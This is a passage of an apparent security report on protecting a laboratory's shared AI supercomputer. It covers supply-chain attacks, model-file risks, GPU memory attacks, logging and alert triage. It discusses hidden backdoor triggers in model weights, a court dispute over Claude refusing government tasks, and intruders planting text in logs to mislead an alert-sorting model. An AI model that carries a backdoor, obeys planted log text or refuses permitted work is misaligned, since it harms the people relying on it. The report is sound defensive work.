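| Building from source | Code that attackers added after the source stage | Malicious source code; closed software |
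| Scanning | Known malware and known flaws | New, disguised or dormant code |
| Trial enclave | Attempts to collect passwords or contact outside computers | Code that outlasts the trial or recognises it |
| Removal | Further use of a bad package | Whatever the package has already stolen |

#### Waiting, and reviewing by hand

Delaying new releases is the mirror's simplest protection. If it had copied them only after seven days, neither the LiteLLM attacks nor the Microsoft one would have reached the cluster, because all the malicious packages were gone within three hours. The risk also depends on how often a machine updates. A machine that installed the newest LiteLLM every hour would have picked up the October release once or twice during the 104 minutes it was on PyPI, while one that updated at a random moment each month would have had a 0.24 percent chance of installing it.

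Waiting a week to install updates would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the malicious updates went undetected for months. Waiting also delays security fixes, so staff need a way to install urgent patches sooner.

Reviewing packages by hand is thorough but slow. At two hours each, HDF5 and its seven dependencies would take 16 hours, and rminer with its 150 would take 302 hours, or about seven and a half working weeks. The example site could do this for its restricted enclave, where a few dozen people use a short list of programs. On the open cluster, it would do better to combine the seven-day wait with automatic checks, because scientists who wait two months for a package will bypass the mirror.

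AI coding agents sometimes invent plausible package names, which attackers can register and fill with malicious code. If an agent on the cluster can install only from the mirror, a request for an invented package fails.

#### Signatures, parts lists and source code

A signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since it was signed. Some publishers also sign a provenance record, which names the source repository and the system that built the file. Such a record might have exposed the October attack. The build records for LiteLLM's container listed the source as "Berri-AI", but the real project is "BerriAI". A program that compared the two names would have rejected the container, though a person could easily have missed the hyphen.

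A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists every component in a program or container and its version. Guo and colleagues warn that containers can hide vulnerable software from some auditing tools. Suppose the example site stores 2,000 containers of 10 gigabytes each. With good SBOMs, staff could find every copy of LiteLLM 1.107.0, the October version, in seconds. Without them, just reading the 20 terabytes would take more than five hours at a gigabyte per second.

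Building from source would probably have avoided the March attack on LiteLLM, because the attackers did not alter its source repository. Staff at supercomputing centres already have the skills, since they build many programs themselves. Sites cannot build closed software this way, such as parts of most GPU drivers, and building from source gives no protection if attackers have altered the source.

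#### Scanning and trials

Guo and colleagues point out that existing malware scanners mostly suit single machines. They are too slow for storage systems that hold a petabyte or more and can slow down running jobs. The paper suggests scanning files when users write them and running later scans in batches.

Scanners also miss well-hidden malicious code. The Hacker News' *8 Malicious PyPI Packages Use Python Dependencies as Keys* (2026) describes packages that use other Python software as the key that unlocks their malware. A scanner that examines such a package alone may find nothing wrong, so staff should test the complete set of packages that a project will use together.

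The March attack shows that attackers can get in through a scanner, so the laboratory should vet security tools as strictly as anything else. For example, HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells protection for AI systems, has joined Prometheus, the reactor project led by Idaho National Laboratory. HiddenLayer may well improve the project's defences, but the project also has to check HiddenLayer's software.

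For the trial, the example site could set aside two isolated nodes that hold fake passwords and have no route to the internet. Running their 16 processors for a week costs $5,376 at $2 per processor-hour. The trial would probably have caught the malicious Agent Framework within minutes, because that software began collecting credentials as soon as Python started and then tried to send them out. A one-week trial would have missed the SolarWinds code, which waited up to two weeks before contacting its operators.

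The same restrictions are useful after approval. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, in Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft's official Python agent framework* (2026), recommends build machines that are deleted after each job, credentials that expire within an hour, and a block on outbound connections to unapproved addresses. A compromised package then "has very little to steal and nowhere to send it". These restrictions are probably the most worthwhile of the measures here because they work even when every earlier check has failed.

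#### Cleaning up

The malicious version may already have stolen credentials, so going back to the last good version is not enough. StepSecurity, one of the firms that caught the Microsoft attack, advises victims to isolate an affected machine before running Python on it again, then rebuild it from a clean base. They must also replace every secret the machine could reach. Replacing stored passwords does not cancel identity tokens that a cloud service has already issued, so staff have to review those separately.

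Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes an October attack on Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. The malicious code ran outside that isolation, on developers' own computers, while they were installing Tensorlake's software. Under some conditions, revoking a stolen token could trigger code that wiped the victim's home folder, so staff should take an infected machine out of service before they revoke its tokens.

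### Model files that can run code

Many model files can contain instructions as well as the numbers that make up the model. Python developers have long saved models with pickle, a general-purpose format that stores instructions for rebuilding whatever a program had in memory. When another program loads the file, it follows those instructions, which may include commands that have nothing to do with the model. A scientist who loads a downloaded model just to try it could therefore give its author control of her account. Some models also come with their own Python code, which runs if the user allows it.

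The AI company Hugging Face developed Safetensors, a file format that avoids this problem. A safetensors file contains a short description of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers, and has no place for commands. By default, PyTorch now loads only weights and a few simple kinds of data from pickle files. However, in 2025 a researcher reported a way around PyTorch's restriction in older versions, and a malformed file of either type can exploit ordinary bugs in any program that reads it.

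The example site can limit its mirror to safetensors files. If a model exists only in pickle, staff can convert it on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and then erase the machine. They should also compare the file's fingerprint with the publisher's. Computing the fingerprint of a 140-gigabyte model takes a little over two minutes at a gigabyte per second.

### Why testing cannot clear a model

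Even weights stored in a safe format can contain a backdoor like the ones Hu and colleagues planted, which ordinary tests missed. Testers who did not know the trigger would have to guess it. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word sequences, which would take about four years to try at a million tests a second. Trying every four-word sequence would take about 200,000 years.

More sophisticated searches for hidden triggers do far better than guessing, and some have recovered triggers that researchers planted. But a search that finds no trigger does not show that the model has none. In 2022, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who trains a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can plant a backdoor that no efficient test of its answers will reveal. The proof assumes only that standard digital signatures are secure. Language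 models are more complicated than classifiers, but the result rules out any efficient test that could clear every kind of model from its answers alone.

The laboratory therefore has to decide whether to use a model based partly on who trained it and what it will be able to do. A model of uncertain origin can waste a week's work if it suggests alloys to try, but it can damage the whole cluster if it runs commands in the management zone. The laboratory should not let any model downloaded from an unknown source run commands there.

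#### The order against DeepSeek

The US government has also begun to exclude models by country of origin. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove products from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download. DHS issued the order on July 24, 2026, and published it on October 20, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). One of DHS's main reasons is that DeepSeek stores data on servers in China, where the authorities can demand it, as CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* reports.

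That concern mostly applies to DeepSeek's own app and online service. A laboratory that ran the downloaded weights on its own nodes, with outside connections blocked, would send no data to DeepSeek. The order still appears to cover this use, and DHS also cites malware and security flaws. Hidden behaviour in the model would be a separate reason for caution, though any country's models could have it.

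The order covers third-party products built with DeepSeek's technology, so a laboratory needs to know what each model was derived from. Someone may have adapted a DeepSeek model and published it under another name. Contractors whose contracts include the relevant clause must report any such product within three business days of identifying it. A model's parts list should name the model it came from, as well as the software that runs it.

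The DHS order does not cover national security systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products*. The Pentagon and the director of national intelligence issued separate orders, and Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) notes that the civilian DHS order is broader. A site with both an open cluster and a classified enclave may therefore have to apply two definitions of a DeepSeek product.

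### Depending on a closed model's vendor

The vendor of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can only send requests to the model. The laboratory therefore cannot take the file's fingerprint, list its parts or put a copy on the mirror. The vendor may see the laboratory's prompts, and it can change the model, withdraw it or raise its price. If the vendor retires a closed model that 40 projects at the example site rely on, and each project needs three days to test a replacement, the change will take 120 working days of scientists' time.

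To reduce this dependence, the laboratory can ask, before it signs a contract, for a model version that stays fixed for a set period and for notice of any change. Each project can test every new version on the same 200 questions with known answers, which would reveal most of the changes that matter to that project. The laboratory can also keep an open model on its own cluster as a fallback, even if that model is somewhat worse. A gateway such as LiteLLM makes it easier to switch between vendors, but it puts the API keys for all of them in one program.

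Hosting a copy of a closed model in a classified cloud keeps prompts inside that cloud and prevents the vendor from changing the copy without the customer's cooperation. But the copy still has the behaviors the vendor trained into it, including a tendency to refuse certain tasks. That limitation was central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

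After Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk on February 27 and March 3, 2026. The label is meant for products that could expose the government to dangers such as spying or sabotage. They also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and banned defence contractors from doing business with the company, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

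The government relied on two laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the courts have reached opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under a law about the risk that an "adversary" may compromise a national security system, calling the government's record "slim". ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that she also found officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government.

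On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2-1 for the Pentagon under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which DHS also used against DeepSeek. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this law is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. The majority held that the government need not show malicious intent.

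The argument for the Pentagon is mainly about reliability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested, and that the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. Commanders cannot easily plan around a tool that may refuse a task. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues against Lin's decision on these grounds, saying that a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty. The appeals court's majority added that the president and the defence secretary should weigh such risks.

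Anthropic's defenders reply that a company that states its limits openly is not a saboteur. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in her dissent that the law does not extend to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The firm worries that the ruling could extend to a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. That requirement is hard to reconcile with an urgent danger.

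The majority's decision did not depend on evidence that Anthropic had tampered with a model, so the designation is poor evidence about whether Claude is safe to install. The technical point about reliability still matters, because any vendor's training can constrain what a model will do long after delivery. A laboratory can check for such constraints by running its real tasks on a model before relying on it. It would be harder to prepare for a government order that removes the model from some of the laboratory's contracts.

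The ruling stands for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse's article appeared on November 20.

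Lin's injunction still blocks the broader designation, so the remaining one applies to the Pentagon's systems and contracts. According to Mondaq, contractors have to remove Anthropic's products only when a Pentagon contracting officer directs them to in writing. At the example site, a Pentagon-funded project might therefore have to stop using Claude while a DOE-funded project keeps it. Staff will need a record of which model each project uses, including models built into other companies' tools.

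## Securing shared processors, storage and building controls

Even a package that has passed every check runs alongside other people's work. Multi-tenancy means that users who should not see each other's work share one machine, and on the example cluster it involves 3,000 people and data from four institutions. *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a NIST draft (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), describes a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared facilities. Users want privacy, model owners want their weights protected from tampering, and the operator has to protect the machines from both groups.

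### Where users meet

| Meeting place | What a neighbour might do | Isolation available | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node | Watch other people's programs, or break out into the operating system | One user per node; containers; virtual machines | Idle processors; usually a few percent of speed for virtual machines |
| Processor memory | Read what the last job left behind, or corrupt data | Clearing between users; error correction | Seconds to minutes per job; up to 10 percent of speed for error correction on some cards |
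| Fast network | Read another job's traffic | Labels that the switches enforce | Almost none |
| Parallel file system | Read anyone's files from a captured machine | Limits on which machines attach and what they see; encryption by project | Little for limits, more for encryption |
| Management controllers | Take over a machine beneath its operating system | A separate network for administrators | No speed, but extra cabling and staff time |

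Two jobs on one node share an operating system. Guo and colleagues point out that people on the same login computer can see each other's commands and submitted jobs, and may be able to use a network port that someone else has opened. Ordinary settings in Linux and the scheduler prevent most of this without reducing speed.

Giving each job a whole node is safer than sharing nodes between jobs, but it wastes processors. Suppose 40 people each run five one-processor jobs on eight-processor nodes. With a node for every job, they occupy 200 nodes and leave 1,400 processors idle, which costs $67,200 a day at $2 per processor-hour. With a node for every person, they occupy 40 nodes and leave 120 processors idle, which costs $5,760 a day. Assigning nodes by person is only slightly less secure, because there is little need to isolate one person's jobs from each other.

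Processors don't necessarily erase their memory when a job ends, so a later program may find fragments of someone else's data there. In their draft HPC overlay, Guo and colleagues tell operators to clear this memory before they reassign a processor. Overwriting 80 gigabytes at 2 terabytes per second takes 0.04 seconds. A full reboot, which also removes leftover programs, takes much longer. If it takes ten minutes and each node is reassigned four times a day, the cluster loses nearly 3 percent of its time, worth about $5,300 a day. The laboratory could clear memory after every job and reboot only when a node passes to a different project.

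On the fast network, nodes read and write each other's memory directly, bypassing the operating system and its protections. The overlay draft states that encrypting this internal traffic may not be practical yet and suggests a private network with no route to the outside. This keeps outsiders away but does not protect a job's traffic from other users on the same network. The switches also have to label each job's traffic and deliver it only to that job's nodes.

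Every server contains a management controller, a small separate computer on the main circuit board. Administrators use it to restart a machine that has stopped responding, monitor its temperature and update its firmware. Because the controller works independently of the operating system, security software there may not notice an intruder who has taken it over. A flaw in MegaRAC, controller software that many server makers use, let anyone who could reach a controller over the network skip the login. In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of weaknesses that attackers are known to exploit.

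The main defence is to put the controllers on a network that only administrators can reach. Malicious firmware is hard to remove because, as Guo and Tomlinson explain, it can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disk. They warn that it becomes a realistic threat when a customer gets full control of a server. If the example laboratory lends whole machines to computer science researchers, it should either reserve those machines for that use permanently or reload their firmware from a trusted copy before anyone else uses them. Newer servers have a tamper-resistant chip that checks firmware before it runs, and the laboratory should require this chip in its next purchase.

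### Why one rogue machine can read every file

NIST warns about rogue machines on the parallel file system. They are a risk because the storage servers usually accept whatever user identity an attached node reports, so someone with administrator rights on that node can claim to be any user.

The cluster's administrators should therefore mount the file system (attach it as if it were a local disk) only on machines they control inside the boundary. Guo and colleagues allow an exception for file systems that themselves properly authenticate each user. At the example site, the rule excludes scientists' workstations, partner institutions' servers and everything in the materials building. People who need files elsewhere can copy them out through the data-transfer nodes, which is slower and leaves a record.

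The rule does not help once an intruder gains administrator rights on a machine inside the boundary, as the intruders of 2020 did. Guo and colleagues write that, depending on how a cluster is set up, an administrator on one compute node may in effect be an administrator on all of them. The laboratory therefore also needs to limit what each group of nodes can access. Lustre, a widely used parallel file system, lets administrators confine a set of nodes to one part of the folder tree and deny administrator rights to requests from those nodes. These limits barely slow the system, but staff have to maintain them as projects start and end.

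Encrypting the whole file system protects the data on a stolen disk, but it doesn't separate users from one another. Giving each project its own key does, and it also keeps storage administrators from reading the files. A modern processor core can decrypt several gigabytes a second, so a node that reads 20 gigabytes a second would use a handful of its cores for decryption. The greater drawback is that nobody can recover the data if a project loses its key. File names may also stay readable, and a name like "supplier_dispute_furnace_3" reveals a lot. Project keys are probably worthwhile for the company's alloy tests but not for x-ray images that will soon be public.

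### Containers and the Isambard-AI trial

Containers are the usual way to run several users' programs on one node. Each container appears to have its own machine, but they all share the host's operating system, so a flaw in the software that sets them up can let a program escape its container.

In July 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to graphics processors. Someone who could run their own container on a shared machine could gain administrator control of the machine and then reach other customers' data and models. NVIDIA rated the flaw 9.0 out of 10 for severity and fixed it in version 1.17.8. NVIDIA had needed two attempts to fix a similar flaw that Wiz found in 2024. Wiz advised treating containers as a weak barrier and putting a stronger one, such as a virtual machine, between users who don't trust each other.

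*Multi-tenant Kubernetes Use Cases for AI, Secure Computing and Data Services* (Watson, Kawafi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team from the University of Bristol and Hewlett Packard Enterprise tried to build stronger separation on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. The team reserved a group of nodes for Kubernetes, a widely used program for starting and managing containers across many machines, and left the largest jobs to the ordinary scheduler. They wanted to support two uses. In one, a secure research environment elsewhere, such as one holding medical records, sends jobs to an isolated part of the supercomputer and collects the results. In the other, researchers, notably users from the UK AI Security Institute, run large models in a closed-off space.

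The fast network was difficult to secure because its traffic bypasses the operating system, and with it the Kubernetes rules about which containers may communicate. The team used an earlier design that gives each job a numeric network label. The network card issues the label only to containers in the right group, and the switches deliver traffic only between containers with the same label. A container cannot change its own group from inside.

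In the tests, containers with the same label could communicate, and they lost contact when the team changed one container's label. The team then gave a third container a victim's identifiers and tried to eavesdrop, but the network card blocked the connection. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one preliminary attack by the people who built the system.

| Arrangement | Delay for a small message | Peak speed |
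|---|---|---|
| Ordinary job, no Kubernetes | 2.22 microseconds | 200 gigabits per second |
| Kubernetes without label isolation | 3.11 microseconds | 200 gigabits per second |
| Kubernetes with label isolation | 3.11 microseconds | 200 gigabits per second |

Isolation itself did not measurably increase the delay, but Kubernetes increased it by 40 percent. That increase would noticeably slow simulations that exchange millions of tiny messages, but not training runs that exchange gigabytes at a time. In the team's setup, a model with 405 billion parameters running across two nodes produced about three times as much text per second as it did with the centre's standard instructions. The team says it had accidentally improved the settings, so the gain is not evidence that isolation makes models faster.

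Several limits would matter at the example site. Jobs that need the fast network currently run with special privileges, which Watson and colleagues acknowledge undermines the purpose of the isolation, and the NVIDIA flaw shows what an escape from a container could lead to. Each isolated group of containers also takes one of only three slots on a network card. The supply of labels ran down because finished jobs kept theirs until someone deleted the job's record, so the team set an expiry time. Storage was limited to encrypted drives inside the nodes. One component came from agricultural sensors and had not been developed for more than a year. The design looks suitable for a small trial in the restricted enclave, but the laboratory should keep whole nodes for its most sensitive projects until the special privileges are removed.

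### Attacks on graphics memory

Separating programs also depends on memory chips keeping each program's data intact. Memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, and reading one row of cells many times in quick succession can flip bits in the next row. Researchers have known of this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computers for more than a decade. *GPUHammer* (2025) was the first to demonstrate it on a graphics processor, using it to ruin the accuracy of another user's AI model.

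Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, went much further on the same card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. From an ordinary account that could run programs on the card, they read another program's secret keys from NVIDIA's own library for post-quantum cryptography, cut a model's accuracy from as much as 80 percent to zero, and took control of the whole computer. The takeover didn't require any other users on the machine, and it worked despite the standard hardware protection that limits what a graphics card may write to main memory.

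The team assumed that error correction was off. This feature stores extra bits so that the card can repair a single flipped bit and detect two. It reduces speed by up to 10 percent and memory by 6 percent on these cards, and the team found two cloud providers that left it off by default. NVIDIA recommends turning error correction on as the main defence.

By September 2026, error correction was no longer a sufficient defence. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four NVIDIA workstation cards and flipped up to 500 times as many bits per gigabyte as the best earlier attack. With error correction on, they crashed an A6000 about once an hour on average and showed that an ordinary user could gain full privileges. A cloud system can take 20 minutes to recover from such a crash, so a card under constant attack would be out of service about a quarter of the time. NVIDIA asked the team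 to keep the work private until August 25, 2026, when it planned to publish a security notice.

All of these attacks were on cards with GDDR6 memory, which is used in workstations and cheaper cloud machines. Large AI clusters mostly use processors with high-bandwidth memory, and nobody had publicly demonstrated such an attack on those when *GPUBreach* appeared in May. They may still be vulnerable. *GPUHammer* cites tests on dedicated equipment that flipped bits in an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, and NVIDIA's Rowhammer notice suggests that several newer generations of its processors may be affected.

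The example laboratory's 4,000 processors are therefore probably safe for now, but the workstation cards in its offices and small test machines are not. The laboratory should still turn on error correction for these cards, because it stops the earlier attacks. If it has 40 of them, it loses at most the computing capacity of four. It should also assume that anyone who can run a program on one of these machines can take the machine over, so the machines should not mount the parallel file system, and cluster administrators should not log in from them.

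### Keeping data from the operator

Confidential computing is meant to protect users from the people who run the cluster, which none of these measures does. It keeps data encrypted in memory while a program uses it and proves to the data's owner what code is running.

*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), another NIST draft, illustrates the steps with an encrypted AI model that analyses sample health records. The operator starts a virtual machine inside a protected area of the processor. The hardware produces a signed report of its configuration and the loaded code. A checking service compares the report with the values the owner expects. A key server that the owner controls releases the model's decryption key only if the report matches, so altered code does not receive the key.

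Confidential computing protects the data from the host's operating system, other users, and an administrator or an intruder with an administrator's password. For the example laboratory, protection against the last two is the greatest benefit, because administrator logins rank third among its assets. Protection has limits even when the hardware works as intended. The operator can still switch the machine off. If the approved code has a bug that leaks data, the hardware will protect the code without stopping the leak. A model's answers can still reveal its training data.

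Engineers at Phala, which sells confidential computing, reported in 2024 that the technology slowed typical language-model queries on one NVIDIA processor by less than 7 percent. They attributed most of the slowdown to encrypting data as it enters and leaves the processor. Training across many nodes is harder to protect because the fast network between them must also be secured.

In autumn 2025, three research teams showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection by attaching a device to its memory.

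| Attack | What the researchers showed | Access and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Read protected data on Intel and AMD servers with older memory | Brief access to the hardware; a $50 device |
| WireTap | Extracted the key that an Intel processor uses to sign its reports | Hands on the hardware and administrator control; about $1,000 |
| TEE.fail | Extracted the report-signing key on current Intel servers, which also undermined the proof for NVIDIA's AI processors; on current AMD servers, extracted keys that a program was using inside a protected virtual machine | Hands on the hardware and administrator control; under $1,000 |

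Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist physical attacks, and neither has announced a fix for existing chips. The stolen report-signing keys from Intel processors are the most serious problem, because whoever has them can forge a report and persuade a data owner to send a key to an unprotected machine. An owner can reduce that risk by accepting reports only from machines whose identities it has recorded.

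The attacks matter less at a guarded site than on a rented rack in a distant data centre, because an outsider would have to get past the fence and the badge readers. But the guards work for the operator, and the owner wanted protection from the operator. Confidential computing addresses most of the alloy company's concern if it fears a hacker on the cluster. To protect itself from the laboratory, the company would also need sealed racks and the right to inspect them, and keeping the tests in-house would be simpler.

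### Power, cooling and doors

An attacker who takes over the computers that run a building can stop a cluster as surely as one who breaks into the cluster itself. The example cluster turns 5 megawatts of electricity into heat, and carrying that heat away takes about 120 litres of water a second if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius. If the flow stops, a dense 100-kilowatt rack with 200 litres of coolant in its loop warms by 10 degrees in under a minute and a half. AI processors slow down and then shut off when they overheat, so an attack on the cooling would probably cause an outage, costing $192,000 a day, and perhaps damage some equipment.

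Operational technology (OT) controls the pumps, chillers, switchgear and backup batteries. Guo and Tomlinson leave it out of their draft because NIST is covering it in a separate effort, so for now a site has to rely on general OT guidance. In May 2025 CISA, the FBI, the Environmental Protection Agency and DOE jointly advised owners to take OT off the public internet, replace default passwords, separate OT from office networks, secure remote access, and practise running equipment by hand.

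Remote access is the hardest of these to refuse, because the companies that supply chillers and coolant pumps often want to monitor and adjust them from their own offices. In 2013 intruders got into the US retailer Target's network with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. British guidance on OT connections, published jointly with CISA and other agencies in January 2026, recommends limiting exposure, bringing connections through a few standard points, logging them, and planning how to cut them off. At the example laboratory, a vendor's connection could stay closed until the vendor asks for it, open for one job through a gateway that requires a second login factor, and close again that evening. The vendor could get routine temperature readings through an outward one-way gateway and would then seldom need to log in.

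For the materials building, the important decision is which systems it must not share with the AI hall.

| System | Danger if shared | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Power feeds and backup power | Sudden swings in the cluster's load, or a fault in the hall, disturb alarms and ventilation | Separate transformers, generators and batteries |
| Ventilation control | An intruder in the hall's controls reaches the fans that keep contaminated air inside | Separate controllers on their own network, with no link to the hall |
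| Chilled water | Loss of cooling in both buildings at once | Separate pumps and controls, and preferably a separate plant |
| Doors and cameras | Equipment vendors in the hall work next to part of the guards' network | A separate system for the hall |
| Vendor access | One stolen vendor login opens both buildings | No shared gateway, account or maintenance laptop |

Shared power is a problem even if nobody hacks the building controls. Processors in a training job work and pause together, so a large job can change a cluster's demand by several megawatts within seconds. Guo and Tomlinson list malicious use of power and heat among the threats from tenants. Someone with an ordinary account and a large allocation might be able to cause these swings deliberately, and an honest scientist's badly written program might cause them by accident. The scheduler could limit how fast power use rises or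 falls, which would help, but a separate transformer is better because it does not depend on software.

The overlay draft lets a site decide, based on its mission, whether the computing zone needs emergency power, because an interrupted job can be restarted. The example site should leave the zone off emergency power, because generators sized for alarms and fans could fail if they also had to supply 5 megawatts of processors.

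Engineers may also want a model on the cluster to run the chillers, since AI has cut cooling bills elsewhere. In December 2025 CISA and Australia's cybersecurity agency advised owners of operational technology to send its data out to an AI system without giving that system persistent access, and warned against letting language models make safety decisions. The laboratory could let a model suggest cooling settings for the AI hall and have an operator enter them. It should not use the model for the materials building's ventilation, because the savings would be small and an error could release the materials that the ventilation is meant to contain.

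## Detecting intrusions, patching and responding

Even with good separation between users, the example site expects about six account takeovers a year. Its staff have to notice them, fix the flaws that intruders exploit and return the cluster to service safely. All three tasks depend on logs, which are time-stamped records of what people and programs did on each machine.

### What to record

OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memorandum from the White House budget office, sets minimum logging requirements for US federal agencies. Logs must show who carried out an action, which machines communicated, which files someone read, changed or destroyed, and who gained extra privileges. Investigators must be able to work out how an intruder got in and how much data the intrusion affected. Agencies have to keep logs searchable for six months and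 retrievable for a year. The rules apply to systems that contractors run for an agency but not to national security systems, so they would cover the example site's open cluster but not its classified enclave.

Storing a supercomputer's logs is expensive. If each of the 500 nodes records 200 events a second at 500 bytes each, the cluster produces 50 megabytes of logs a second, or 4.3 terabytes a day. A year's logs would take up nearly 1,600 terabytes, more than three times the size of the four institutions' data.

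The draft HPC overlay by Guo and colleagues calls for the most detailed logging in the management zone, followed by the access zone, with the storage and computing zones last. An administrator's command in the management zone can change every computer, and every user enters through the access zone. In the computing zone, parallel jobs repeat the same event on many nodes, and heavy logging slows the work. The draft based this order on guidance for a 2021 memorandum. OMB rescinded that memorandum on May 22, 2026, 18 days after NIST published the final overlay. A site should check the order against the final text, though the reasons for it still apply.

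If the site records every event from the 20 machines in its management and access zones, and keeps one event in 20 from the computing nodes, it would store about 390 gigabytes a day, or 142 terabytes a year. Staff can get much of the reduction in events from the computing nodes by merging duplicates, such as recording 400 nodes opening the same settings file as one entry with a count. They should be most reluctant to drop records of administrator-level actions, which Guo and colleagues consider riskier to lose than other events.

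However, the laboratory can't ignore the computing nodes. OMB expects agencies to collect their planned logs from at least 90 percent of each system's equipment and software within 320 days of new guidance from CISA. The 500 nodes make up most of the cluster, so recording a few kinds of event from every node is better than recording everything from some of them.

By August 2023, 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for the level of logging required under the old rules, and they cited a lack of staff among other reasons, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026).

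Logs also need protection, because intruders delete them, as the attackers on LiteLLM did in October. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that the guidance, published in August 2026, distinguishes logs that must be searchable at once, logs that can sit in cheaper storage, and logs that nobody may alter. The example site could copy its management-zone logs to a server that accepts new entries but no changes, run by people who do not administer the cluster. Many clusters have nodes without disks, which have nowhere to keep their records if the central log server fills up or fails. Guo and colleagues therefore want staff to get an early warning of such problems.

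### Why most alerts are false

Some intruders break a clear rule, for example by trying to log in to a storage server. Others use a stolen account to do things its owner might do. To catch them, software learns what each user normally does and raises an alert when the account's activity differs. Scientists often do unusual things for legitimate reasons, which can trigger false alerts. A chemist may read 50 gigabytes on most days and 5 terabytes in the week before a conference.

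Suppose the example cluster has 100,000 sessions a day, counting jobs, file transfers and agents' connections, and that the software wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent sessions but never misses a real misuse. If about four of the six yearly takeovers are visible only in the user's behaviour, one occurs roughly every 100 days. Over that time the software examines 10 million sessions and raises 10,000 false alarms and one real alert. Each alert therefore has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, even though the software classifies 99.9 percent of sessions correctly.

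Reviewing 100 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take nearly 17 hours, which is full-time work for two analysts. After dismissing thousands of false alarms, they would probably dismiss the real one too. For one alert in ten to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million sessions.

Better software is unlikely to get there alone. Changing what it watches helps more.

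| What the software watches | False alarms in 100 days | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Every session | 10,000 | Nothing, in theory |
| Each of 3,000 accounts, once a day | 300 | Up to a day's delay |
| Sessions with a second, unrelated warning sign that 1 percent of innocent sessions show | 100 | Intruders who show only one sign |
| 200 administrator sessions a day | 20 | Takeovers of ordinary accounts |
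| A decoy login that nobody has a reason to use | Close to none | Intruders who never try it |

The first four rows assume the same 0.1 percent rate, and real warning signs are rarely independent. For example, a scientist who travels to a conference may log in from a new country and copy a lot of data on the same day. The site should probably start with the decoy and the administrators, which raise the fewest false alarms. It can then add the daily check of accounts, which has several chances to catch an intruder who stays for a week.

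The same imbalance appears on the open internet. In October 2026, after two flaws were disclosed in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites, the hosting company Webglobe received thousands of suspicious requests. In *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, a company-sponsored article on Lupa.cz, its technical chief said that reporting thousands of repelled attacks would have been untrue, because most of the requests came from tools that check whether a server is vulnerable.

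In the DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Took Actions* (2026), DOE officials also described fatigue from the large number of threat indicators, which are details such as addresses that attackers have used. The inspector general found no effect on information sharing in 2023 and 2024. Lee argues that supercomputing centres have too few analysts and lack the records of normal behaviour that such software needs.

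A language model could sort the alerts before staff review them. Under CISA's guidance, staff should treat the model's conclusions as derived data, keep them alongside the original records, and review actions with serious consequences themselves. This caution makes sense on a cluster because an intruder can plant text in the logs to mislead the model.

### Patching a machine that should not stop

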